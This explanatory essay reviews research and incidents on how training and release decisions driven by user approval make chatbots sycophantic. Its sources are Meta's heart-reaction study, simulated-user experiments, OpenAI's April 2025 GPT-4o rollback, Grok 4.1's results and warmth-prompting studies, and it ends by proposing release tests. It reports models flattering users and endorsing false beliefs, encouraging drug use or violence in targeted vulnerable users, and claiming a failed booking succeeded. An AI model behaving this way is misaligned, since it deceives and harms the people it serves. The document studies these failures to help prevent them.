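Meta has trained a model on its users' reactions and tested it on live traffic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the "Love reaction", a heart that people can attach to a message from its Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers collected a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart.

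They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model. They weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3 for all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
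| 0.1 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from offline tests. The 9.7% gain has a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow because Meta assigned users to versions but calculated it as if every prompt were independent, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

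People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. As a result, the version that gave hearts the most weight began to end conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

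The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Training on such a reward does little to teach a model to correct users.

But Meta did not measure sycophancy, so the study is only indirect evidence that training on approval makes a product agree with users' false beliefs. It is good evidence that such training changes a live product in ways its makers did not want.

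### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) measured harmful agreement directly, but with simulated users. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's messages. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios.

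Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' political views, including extreme ones. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or become violent. It also learned to say that a ticket booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users disliked hearing about an error and could not see the tool.

At first, every simulated user in the therapy scenario gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The researchers then reduced these users to 2% of the total, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot still learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement, recognizing them from background details, and gave everyone else appropriate answers. This is possible because the reward formula applies to each prompt separately, so good ratings from independent-minded users don't discourage bad advice to a dependent one.

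Such a change would barely affect average scores. Williams and colleagues ran two public sycophancy tests on the trained models and often found no increase. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model's scores on these tests matched the original's.

The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely changed the harmful behavior, even at 75% of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on the public tests. Having a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking scenario, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

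The results depend on how the researchers designed the users. They instructed the exploitable users to reward bad behavior. They also describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic, the one in which a user's later experience affects the ratings. The experiment shows what training on ratings can produce if such users exist, but not how many real users rate this way. The general pattern is more believable because Wen and colleagues found that training made real evaluators accept more wrong answers.

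### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved both training on user ratings and an A/B test. For its April update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

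The combined model's results looked good in offline evaluations and in an A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, but the company's release process did not test for sycophancy.

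OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update based on a few people's impressions. It chose to release the update, and the rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring an earlier version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

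OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores reply B 0.3 higher than reply A, and the thumbs signal scores reply A 0.5 higher than reply B. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, reply B leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, reply A leads by 0.02. At β = 0.1, a model that gave reply A 50% of the time before training would give it 10% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

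OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change it caused. The company's accounts also leave some doubt about how new the signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, blames too much focus on "short-term feedback" and says the company already used thumbs ratings to shape its models.

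In the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI created many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

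The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating users. Three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal tests, but the warning sounds much more specific in the newspaper's version.

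Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report, more firmly than OpenAI did publicly, that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, may have had a milder form of the same fault, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

### Choosing releases by A/B test

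A company could remove user ratings from training and still select for agreeableness when it chooses which version to release. Suppose it builds five versions whose A/B scores correlate at 0.3 with how agreeable they are. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the best of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will then be about 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations more agreeable than the average candidate, which is hard to notice. But if each round starts from the last winner and the new candidates vary as much as before, the model will be about 3.5 standard deviations more agreeable after ten releases.

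This calculation describes a risk, but there is little evidence from real releases. HH won its A/B test, but OpenAI had also trained it on thumbs ratings, so the test may only have failed to block the release of a model that was already sycophantic.

The results xAI reported for its Grok 4.1 model are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The release announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), says the company quietly sent live traffic to early builds of the model for two weeks in November 2025. In blind comparisons, users preferred these builds to the previous model 64.78% of the time.

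On the day of the release, xAI also published the results of a sycophancy test in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). In the test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it answered directly. xAI writes that training the new model to be less sycophantic worked, presumably compared with the same model before that step, but the released model still went along with the user about three times as often as Grok 4.

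Nobody has shown that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them. xAI had also trained it for style and personality, with other AI models supplying the reward, and reported that it made fewer factual errors when users looked for information. The case still shows that a model can win a blind comparison on live traffic while becoming much worse on a sycophancy test.

Companies can make the same selection before any user sees a new version. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot with the reward model that predicts hearts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that without those checks, relying on the score would put too much weight on a positive tone. A team that used only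 the score would reject a less flattering model without A/B testing it.

### Prompt and model changes by teams that train nothing

A team that builds on another company's model can't add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, but it can respond to low ratings by prompting the chatbot to be warmer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how warmth affects accuracy, mostly by training models to be warmer and in one experiment by using prompts alone.

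For the training experiments, the researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some tests, they added an emotional remark or a wrong belief to the question.

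| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for questions with nothing added is below 10. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest one, so a team that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth, not the retraining itself, caused the extra errors.

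The prompting experiment is the most relevant one for product teams. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of three models instead of training them to be warm, accuracy still often fell, though by less than after training and not for every model and task. It fell most when the user stated a wrong belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 points for Llama 70B. These models are now old, and newer ones may separate tone from content better.

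The harm from training a model to be warm may also depend on the examples a developer uses. People in real conversations are often warm instead of honest, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that are warm but still disagree, such as those of skilled therapists. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) try something similar for a related problem, which is that warm models resist harmful requests less. They rewrite the training conversations so that the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm and calming.

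Prompts can also reduce sycophancy. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026, in Korean) cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to just agree cut the replies that validated delusions by 73.8%. The article also describes an experiment by Hall and Hart with 438 people, in which a popular model with no special instructions affected users in much the same way as one told to validate them. A team that writes nothing about agreement in its prompt may therefore start with an agreeable chatbot.

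A/B testing may lead a team to remove an instruction against flattery. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, users were less satisfied with a chatbot that judged claims on their merits than with the ordinary version. A team that kept only the prompt lines that raise satisfaction would have deleted that instruction.

The shop could make the same mistake. In the invented sample of its rated replies, 70% of customers approved of a correct answer they didn't want, and 90% approved of a wrong answer they had hoped for. Suppose a new prompt tells the chatbot to avoid disappointing people, and it then wrongly allows 30% of late returns instead of 10%. Approval among customers asking about late returns would rise from 72% to 76%, while wrong answers would triple.

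Changing the model can have the same effect, even if the shop doesn't edit its prompt. Grok became more sycophantic between versions 4 and 4.1. If the shop's provider switched to a new model with a similar increase in sycophancy, the shop's chatbot would probably agree with more mistaken customers the next day. Memory features may add to the problem. OpenAI has seen stored information about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

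These findings show that prompts and model choice can change how much a chatbot agrees with users. None of the studies followed a product team as it revised its prompt in response to ratings, so it is unknown how often teams make their products more sycophantic this way.

### Ratings also reveal real faults

Companies have good reason to collect feedback. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in April 2025 users exposed the company's mistake within days of the release, after offline tests had missed it. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the reward favored correction on most questions, so training on it would have made the model less sycophantic on those questions. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together, and that people often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct.

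The objection supports using complaints to find problems, but it is a much weaker defense of using ratings as a target. Suppose the shop's staff read 100 conversations with a thumbs-down and find that 60 contain a real fault, while 40 contain a correct answer the customer didn't want, like reply B. The staff can fix the 60 faults and leave the 40 correct answers alone. Training on the ratings would treat all 100 as mistakes and make reply B less likely.

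User feedback can also reverse over time. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it a few days later. Flattery may be pleasant at first and irritating after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. The vocal users may also have been unusual. In August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, some people complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend.

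That reaction put pressure on the company again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Growth doesn't require flattery, but HH had won partly because users were more likely to return daily.

### Sycophancy tests as a release condition

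After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioral problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is its testers' judgment. It planned to offer volunteers an early test phase and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That added weight may do little to prevent sycophancy if a company measures satisfaction by whether people return. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, so a retention metric might favor the same cheerful tone.

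Other developers now test for sycophancy too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) lists sycophancy among the harmful tendencies that the company measures and penalizes in training, with a language model as the judge. The company's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under its new name, SpaceXAI, has a section on sycophancy among its standard tests. Using a language model to judge sycophancy has a weakness, because flattery was the hardest design rule for judge models to recognize in the *EUDAIMONIA* tests.

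A company can publish a bad test result and still release the model, as xAI did with Grok 4.1 after measuring a rise in sycophancy. A rule that no new version may be more sycophantic than the one it replaces would have blocked the release. Sycophancy remained a problem in 2026 despite more testing, when Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini followed the user's stated opinion on roughly three-quarters of two-option questions.

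Developers can also correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the returns example, λ = 0.1 × ln(7.4) = 0.2, which cancels the gap exactly and leaves reply A at 50%. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from agreeing more than it did before. It doesn't remove sycophancy that was there at the start. They have not trained a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a reply endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. Han and colleagues suggest a simpler correction for Meta's chatbot, which is to count predicted hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness.

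A product team that doesn't train models can still set a release condition. Before every prompt or model change, the shop could run the hopeful version of the returns question and block the release if the chatbot allows too many late returns. If it gives no wrong answers in 60 independent runs, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. Because models can learn to treat some users differently, the test set should also include customers who sound sad, customers whose stored profiles describe them as loyal or easily persuaded, and long conversations in which the customer keeps insisting. The condition works best if the team writes down the limit before seeing the A/B results, since OpenAI's managers had to weigh their testers' doubts against numbers that already looked good.
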